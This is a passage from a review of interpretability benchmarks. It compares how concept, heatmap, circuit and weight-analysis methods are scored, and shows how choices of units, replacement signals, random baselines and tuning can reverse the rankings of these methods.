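| The final layer's own weights | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 |
| Same vectors, random importances | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random vectors and importances | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's test rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it to the network's own final layer. It never uses the importances, so errors in them don't affect the score. ConceptSHAP's test trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation, and it scored random concepts higher than the true ones, probably because random vectors preserve enough of the activation for a network that large to recover the label. In both cases, much of the apparent faithfulness came from network components applied after the explanation, which a person reading the explanation doesn't have.

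The second row also shows that agreement on the label is a weak test. With random importances, SURF's substitute still gave the right label 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven concept methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same label as the network | Probability distance | Rank correlation of all class scores |
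|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The values in the last column, which ignores overall scale, are low too. The poor results therefore can't be explained just by methods ranking the concepts correctly but using a different scale from the network's scores, which would distort the probabilities. A stronger objection is that most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. An explanation of "duck" built this way was never meant to reproduce the "duck" score of a photograph of a piano. Someone who wants to know why one photograph got its label may care little about that error,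 but someone who wants to predict the classifier's behaviour in general should.

As the number of concepts grew, the errors of MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily and then levelled off, but several other methods barely improved or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because the altered activations may be unrealistic, and they did not include any in their comparison.

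SURF works only on the final layer, where the calculation is linear. In the ResNet-50 test, pooling merges the positions in the image before that layer, so the score doesn't measure whether a method locates its concepts correctly.

The test also has no obvious version for heatmaps. SHAP and Integrated Gradients values add up to the change from the baseline, so anyone who knows the baseline score can recover the image's score exactly, even if the values credit the wrong parts of the image. A useful test would have to predict the score of a changed image from the heatmap. LIME makes such predictions, and in the two-duck example it predicted 1.25 for a photograph that scored 1.

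The prospects are better for weight analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same kind of measurement, the rise in loss, to compare their weight decomposition with transcoders, and so scored a method based on weights and one based on activations on the same scale.

### Human performance

The most inclusive measure could be how well an explanation helps a person predict what the model will do, since people can in principle use any kind of explanation. For concepts, Poché and colleagues say that a user who can predict the concepts from the input, and the output from the concepts, can simulate the model. Their library includes ConSim, an automated test based on this idea.

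The faulty bird classifier shows how such a test could compare all three families. It added ±1 for the bird and ±2 for the background. Suppose a person has to predict its label for a duck on grass. Someone who has read the weights knows that the background outweighs the bird and correctly answers "landbird". Someone with the Integrated Gradients map of a duck on a lake, which gives the lake twice as much credit as the duck, might guess the same. The SHAP map gives both equal credit, and the occlusion map gives both zero. A concept map would only identify the grass. The share of correct predictions would rank the five explanations without converting any of them into parts or components.

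The result would also depend on the person reading the explanation. Bad explanations would score badly, as the uninformative maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* did. But a faithful explanation would also score badly if people misread it, and a weight analysis could fail because it is too large for anyone to keep in mind.

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than testing their predictions. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people. Their benchmark, PASTA, covers 20 heatmap and concept methods on four collections of images. The annotators rated, for example, whether an explanation matched their own reasons for the label, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. They also rated how much the explanation changed when the researchers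 altered the image.

The annotators preferred heatmaps on every question except one of the six, which concerned strong changes to images that the model had misclassified. The concept explanations came from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then derive the label from them, while the heatmaps mostly explained ordinary classifiers. The ratings may partly reflect this difference between the classifiers. A concept bottleneck explanation also gives one value per concept and no locations, so the result doesn't apply to concept maps.

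Ratings measure plausibility, and Kazmierczak and colleagues produced good evidence that plausibility can differ greatly from faithfulness. They trained a network to predict the ratings, then modified RISE to favour masks with high predicted ratings. When they ignored the classifier's output entirely, the maps highlighted regions that had not mattered to the classifier and missed some that had. They also used predicted ratings to choose the most appealing of several heatmaps for each image. This did not lower a standard measure of faithfulness, which was 0.063 for the chosen maps and 0.058 on average. But both values are close to zero, so the maps had little faithfulness to begin with by this measure.

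The predicted ratings are only a rough substitute for human ratings. Their rank correlation with the annotators' most common answer was at best about 0.50 when the question was whether an explanation matched one's own reasons, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. When the question was how easy the explanation was to understand, the figures were 0.25 and 0.72.

Two measures based on human judgement can also disagree. In Elisha and colleagues' user study, participants matched concepts to examples more accurately with the older method, ACE, than with MCD. But they found 62% of MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% of ACE's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither task asked participants to predict what the classifier would do.

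### Which methods each benchmark accepts

| Benchmark | Shared unit | Attribution maps | Concept methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | Importance of a bird part | Yes | Only if converted into part importances, as with ConEx | No |
| MIB, circuit track | Connections in a language model | Attribution to components, not to words or pixels | No | Not among the tested methods, though the format could take it |
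| MIB, concept track | Effect of swapping features | No | Yes, as features of an activation | Only if it supplies such features |
| SURF | Error in the predicted class scores | No | Yes, on the final layer | The final layer's weights serve as the perfect score |
| PASTA | Human ratings | Yes | Yes, from concept bottleneck models | No |
| Prediction by people | Correct predictions of the model's output | Yes | Yes | Possible in principle |

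None of the five established tracks currently accepts all three families. MIB's circuit track comes closest to accepting weight analysis, because submissions score each connection and researchers don't have to run the model to compute the scores. A researcher could submit the "virtual weights" between layers. Unmodified, these would probably do badly, since the same weights apply to every task and the benchmark tests which connections matter for one task. Multiplying each weight by how often both ends of its connection are active on the task's prompts, as Chen and colleagues did for image concepts, might help.

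### A common task with a planted shortcut

Researchers could score all three families of methods by how well they predict the effect of a planted shortcut. Suppose they train a set of image classifiers, some on photographs where a small tag appears only with the label "waterbird" and some on photographs without the tag. They then add the tag to 100 test images of other birds and count how many of each network's predictions change to "waterbird". This count is the true value that every method has to predict, and it doesn't depend on any explanation.

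Say the tag changes 90 labels in a faulty network and 4 in a normal one. Method A predicts 80 and 70, and method B predicts 60 and 20.

| | Faulty network (true value 90) | Normal network (true value 4) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80, error 10 | 70, error 66 | 38 |
| Method B | 60, error 30 | 20, error 16 | 23 |

Method A is closer on the faulty network but would flag almost any network as faulty. The heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments would fail in the same way, because they marked the tag whether or not the classifier used it. The normal networks are therefore as important as the faulty ones. Some normal networks should represent the tag without using it, so that a method can't succeed just by finding the tag.

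Each family of methods would need a rule for turning its output into a prediction. For heatmaps, the prediction could be the tag's average share of the credit over many images. For concept methods, it could be the strength of the tag concept multiplied by its importance for the label. For weight analysis, it could be the total strength of the paths from the tag's features to the label. Researchers could calibrate each rule on a few practice networks with known values, but would then have to keep it fixed. Otherwise, the prediction's accuracy could come from a flexible rule instead of the explanation, as it did with ConceptSHAP's extra network.

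The researchers would also need to give every method the same information. Naming the tag in advance would help concept methods most, because their users could collect examples of it, just as knowing the bird parts helped ConEx. A fair test would include a round in which the researchers reveal only that there may be a shortcut. It would also have to limit the number of images and labels, and forbid adding the tag and counting the changed labels, since that is how the researchers get the true value.

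Choosing a network may be the hardest part. ConEx makes its maps only for convolutional networks, the eigenvector method of Pearce and colleagues needs bilinear layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet applied their decomposition to vision models. A small vision transformer would suit most of the remaining methods. Even then, a weight analysis would be scored only on what it revealed about the tag, so a correct account of the rest of the network would not raise its score.

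## Why can two benchmarks rank the same methods differently?

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests four circuit-finding methods on fourteen tasks. Ten use small transformers that contain a circuit specified in advance, and the other four use language models that learned their mechanisms in training.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG score connections with plain and integrated gradients, like the best methods in MIB's circuit track. ACDC prunes connections by testing what happens when it replaces their signals. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. All the circuits for a task were the same size. The table shows the percentage of new prompts on which a circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the year task, it shows the percentage on which the circuit completed a year late enough to be correct.

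| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten built-in circuits | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Names (trained model) | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Later year (trained model) | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python documentation (trained model) | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronyms (trained model) | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

EAP-IG came first on all ten tasks with built-in circuits but on only one of the other four. Edge-SP came first on two of those four and last on the other two. Some gaps are too small to matter, such as the 0.1 points between the best two methods on the years task, but Edge-SP's deficit of about 50 points on the acronyms task does matter.

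### Models with a built-in circuit

Benchmark designers build circuits into models because nobody has a complete account of a trained model's mechanism to check answers against. Tracr, for example, compiles a program into a transformer, so its users already know the computation. InterpBench, the source of the ten tasks above, is a collection of "semi-synthetic" transformers with specified circuits.

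A drawback of specified circuits is that they may be easier to find than learned ones. Geng and colleagues caution that the InterpBench models lack the full complexity of the mechanisms language models learn. Similarly, SPD, a parameter decomposition method, succeeded on toy networks, but that success didn't carry over to language models.

Success on one artificial problem may not carry over to another. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder and counted how many of the true directions each found. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much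 rarer than others, as in real networks, it recovered 43%. The other three kinds recovered 7% to 9% here, mainly the most common features.

In the second setting, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. A benchmark based on reconstruction would therefore rank them about equally, while one based on recovered features would rank TopK far above the others. Reconstruction is a weak test because different directions can add up to the same activation. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a single feature pointing along the diagonal reconstructs it just as well.

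Benchmarks can also score circuits in different ways when the correct circuit is known. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model slightly more often than the correct, built-in circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. On one task, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% agreement and the built-in circuit averaged 97.8%. A benchmark that scores behaviour would rate EAP-IG's circuits above the built-in circuit on those nine tasks, which can't happen if the benchmark scores overlap with the built-in circuit.

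### Many explanations can fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

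The researchers tried two common strategies. They first listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logical step consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. As in MIB's concept track, a match had to hold when they swapped internal values between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

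The first count probably includes many near-duplicates, because a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. But duplicates can't explain why two different algorithms both passed. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such toy networks differ drastically from language models. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, so networks that must use their neurons for many tasks may be less ambiguous. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

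A smaller case shows how this affects rankings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A and B can stand in for each other, like the two ducks in the photograph. Suppose that three methods each report a different circuit, and that an earlier publication named A as the circuit.

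| Circuit reported | Matches the network's outputs | Number of parts | Predicts the output when someone forces a unit to 1 | Match with the published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | 1 | Only if the unit is A | Exact |
| B | Always | 1 | Only if the unit is B | None |
| A and B | Always | 2 | Always | Includes it, with one extra part |

A benchmark that checks only outputs gives all three methods the same score. If it also rewards small circuits, A and B tie, ahead of the circuit with both. A benchmark that forces units to new values ranks the circuit with both highest. One that scores methods against the published circuit gives zero to the method that found B, even though B does exactly what A does.

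Extra interventions solve the problem here because the researcher knows which units to force. In a large network, the backup route may be active only for some inputs, and finding the intervention that exposes it can be as hard as finding the circuit.

One response, which Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable, is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it makes good predictions and lets people control the network. This position suits someone who wants to edit a model. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know whether a model has one dangerous mechanism or two, because disabling A in the example would change nothing.

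### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

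Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way on networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check exposed this problem in some heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of the same models with random weights.

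The researchers scored each feature by having a language model describe it, then having a language model judge whether the tokens marked in texts fitted that description. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but at the smallest the trained network scored higher. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that a word such as "lake" had no consistent representation. Scores fell to near chance, which shows that the test does not give everything a high score.

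A benchmark that scores only descriptions may favour methods that find simple features. The random network used as a control still gives "lake" a consistent vector, and a feature that responds only to "lake" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

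Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature is active. In the third, each feature direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the paper's summary figures, these baselines score close to ordinary autoencoders on four common measures.

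| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a serious problem for the measures, but "random" is slightly misleading for the third version. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, training can still determine 36% of its squared length. The other two versions also train whatever they don't freeze. The comparison shows that an autoencoder can score well without learning most of its directions freely, but all three versions still learn something.

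*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, p is below 0.05 only if none of them matches the trained network, in which case it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

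The test changed the conclusions of some ordinary probing experiments. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since probes can find it in the random copies too. Word vectors already carry much of it, and enough survives a pass through random layers.

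A randomisation test can establish different things depending on which parts of the model are randomised. In a test of how Pythia-160m represents the location of places, researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 38% after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers add something to what the word vectors already contain.

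Subtracting the random score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A scores 0.80 on a trained network and 0.75 on random ones, while method B scores 0.72 and 0.50. A ranks higher on the raw score, but B ranks higher on the gain from training (0.22 versus 0.05). The gain is the better measure for someone interested in what the network learned. It is weak evidence about which of two explanations of the trained network is right, and the paper describes passing the test as a low bar.

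### Counting parts

Many benchmarks compare explanations of equal size, so the ranking can depend on what counts as one part of an explanation. For example, in a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, a transcoder feature has a reading vector and a writing vector of 768 numbers each. A rank-one piece of the layer's first weight matrix has one vector of 768 numbers and one of 3,072. Suppose two methods preserve the model's predictions equally well with the following explanations.

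| Method | Parts in use | Numbers per part | Numbers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, transcoder features | 20 | 1,536 | 30,720 |
| B, pieces of the weight matrix | 12 | 3,840 | 46,080 |

B has the smaller explanation if the benchmark counts parts, but A does if it counts parameters. The number of parts is a reasonable guide to how much a person has to read, while the number of parameters measures how much detail the explanation contains. VPD's initial lead over transcoders didn't depend on which of the two was counted.

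The same circuit can have two sizes, depending on which connections are counted. For one InterpBench task, the listed graph has 30 connections. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only these could leave out signals that the benchmark's own procedure preserves. To reproduce the original computation, they had to keep every outgoing connection of each listed component, 587 in all. A circuit of 100 connections would look too large compared with the first count but very compact compared with the second.

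Measures of overlap between circuits have a similar weakness. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then tested whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same circuit. They found largely the same circuit when comparing the ten top-scoring attention heads in each model, but largely different circuits when comparing groups of connections, where the overlap was sometimes close to that of a random baseline.

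Much of the agreement between heads came from how the procedure broke ties. If 20 heads have the same score in both models and a program picks the first ten on the list for each model, the two selections will be identical. If it picks ten at random for each model, the selections will share only five heads on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

### What replaces the rest of the network

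To test a circuit, a researcher has to replace the signals from outside it. MIB uses signals from a counterfactual prompt, Gao and colleagues used average values, and other researchers use zeros. This choice can reverse a ranking, much as the choice of replacement pixel did for heatmaps.

Suppose a network computes its score by adding two signals, a and c. The signal a is 3 for the half of the prompts whose correct answer is "yes" and 0 for the rest, whose correct answer is "no". The signal c is always 4, so the score is 7 for "yes" prompts and 4 for "no" prompts. One method reports a as the circuit, and another reports c. The table shows each circuit's scores for the two kinds of prompt and its average error.

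| Replacement for the missing signal | Circuit with a | Circuit with c | Better circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its average | 7 and 4, error 0 | 5.5 and 5.5, error 1.5 | a |
| Zero | 3 and 0, error 4 | 4 and 4, error 1.5 | c |

The signal a contains everything that distinguishes the two answers. It loses under zero replacement only because the network normally adds 4 to it.

Geng and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen in practice. They took circuits from earlier research, swapped some of the connections for others, and formed pairs of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit that agreed more often with the full model on new prompts also had the better score on a standard faithfulness measure based on KL divergence. On the year task, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs when signals from other prompts replaced those of the missing connections,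 and in 53.4% when zeros replaced them. In the reversed pairs under zero replacement, the circuit with the better score agreed with the full model less often, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

Zeros are sometimes a better choice than averages. When the researchers compared the published circuit for the names task with altered versions of it, the score was wrong in 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

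The same problem affected the circuits that the four methods found. In the trained language models, the score ranked the worse of two circuits from the same method higher in 18.0% of pairs with signals from other prompts, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. The rates were lower in the InterpBench models, at 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%. A scoring rule that looks dependable on built-in circuits may therefore be less dependable on the networks that people want to explain.

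These figures need some care because Geng and colleagues always judged which circuit was better by filling the gaps with signals from other prompts. A score that fills them the same way has an advantage over one that uses zeros or averages. If the circuits were judged with a different replacement rule, the order of the error rates might reverse. Mistakes that remain when the score and the judging test use the same rule are better evidence of a general problem, although many are small. In the edited circuits for the trained models, the median loss in those cases was 1 percentage point.

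To find the cause, the researchers took 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that gave the better circuit the better score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. This supports the idea that circuits depend on signals the test removes, as a depends on c in the example. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute. The 96% also doesn't measure how often restoring signals would make a correct ranking wrong.

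### Tuning and labelled data

Tuning can reverse a ranking if it improves one method more than another. Suppose method A scores 70 with its default settings and method B scores 60. After a researcher tries 20 settings for each, A reaches 74 and B reaches 81. A benchmark that uses default settings would rank A first, and one that lets participants tune the methods would rank B first.

Geng and colleagues gave every method at most 30 minutes per run and limited Edge-SP to 300 updates. A method that learns its circuit gradually may need more, which could partly explain Edge-SP's poor result on acronyms.

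Two benchmarks can also rank methods differently because they provide different amounts of labelled data. With five labelled photographs of water, a linear separator may learn to detect the colour blue, and an autoencoder feature found without labels may locate water better. With 5,000 photographs, the separator will probably do better. A benchmark with few labels and one with many would then rank the two methods differently, even if both benchmarks were sound. Advance information about the test can also affect the results, as it did for ConEx.

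The evidence that tuning and labelled data affect rankings is less direct than the evidence for units and replacements. The closest to a controlled experiment is the comparison between VPD and transcoders, where VPD lost its lead once the transcoders were also trained on the model's final predictions, but this changed the training target rather than the amount of tuning or labelled data. A cleaner experiment would run the same methods several times and change only the number of settings tried or the number of labels.

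### Should researchers compare methods or models?

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, think computer vision researchers have spent too much effort comparing methods. They argue that the existing tools are mature enough to study how interpretable today's models are and whether newer ones are any better. Part of the work would use those tools to compare what different models represent and compute. The harder part would measure whether people who rely on a model can understand it. Colin and colleagues want those people to be independent evaluators, because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

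Experiments in which the order of the models changed less than their scores give this view some support. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's four networks kept their order whichever language model described the weights. Sheng and Fu similarly compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, ranking them by circuit size. Within each type of circuit they extracted, the order stayed the same under either a repeated extraction or a change in how they represented attention heads. A fixed procedure can be biased and still rank models consistently if the bias affects them all equally.

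The argument for continuing to benchmark methods is that this condition often fails. For example, someone comparing models with FunnyBirds could conclude that BagNet is easier to understand when it scores well because it suits the test. Heap and colleagues' results are more worrying, because a score that can't distinguish a trained network from a random one is a poor guide to which of two trained networks is easier to understand.

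Benchmarks also matter to people who have only one model to inspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from incorrect understanding among the field's risks and proposes a common framework for evaluating its claims. A safety team could know that a model is more interpretable than its predecessor and still not know whether a particular explanation of it is right.

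Measuring human understanding directly, as Colin and colleagues propose, avoids some technical disputes about units and replacements, but researchers still have to choose a method because evaluators need some kind of explanation to study. Researchers could test several methods on several models. If evaluators predict model Y better than model X with heatmaps, concept maps and circuits alike, the conclusion that Y is easier to understand doesn't depend on the method. If they predict X better with heatmaps but Y better with circuits, researchers have to decide which method to trust before they can rank the two models.
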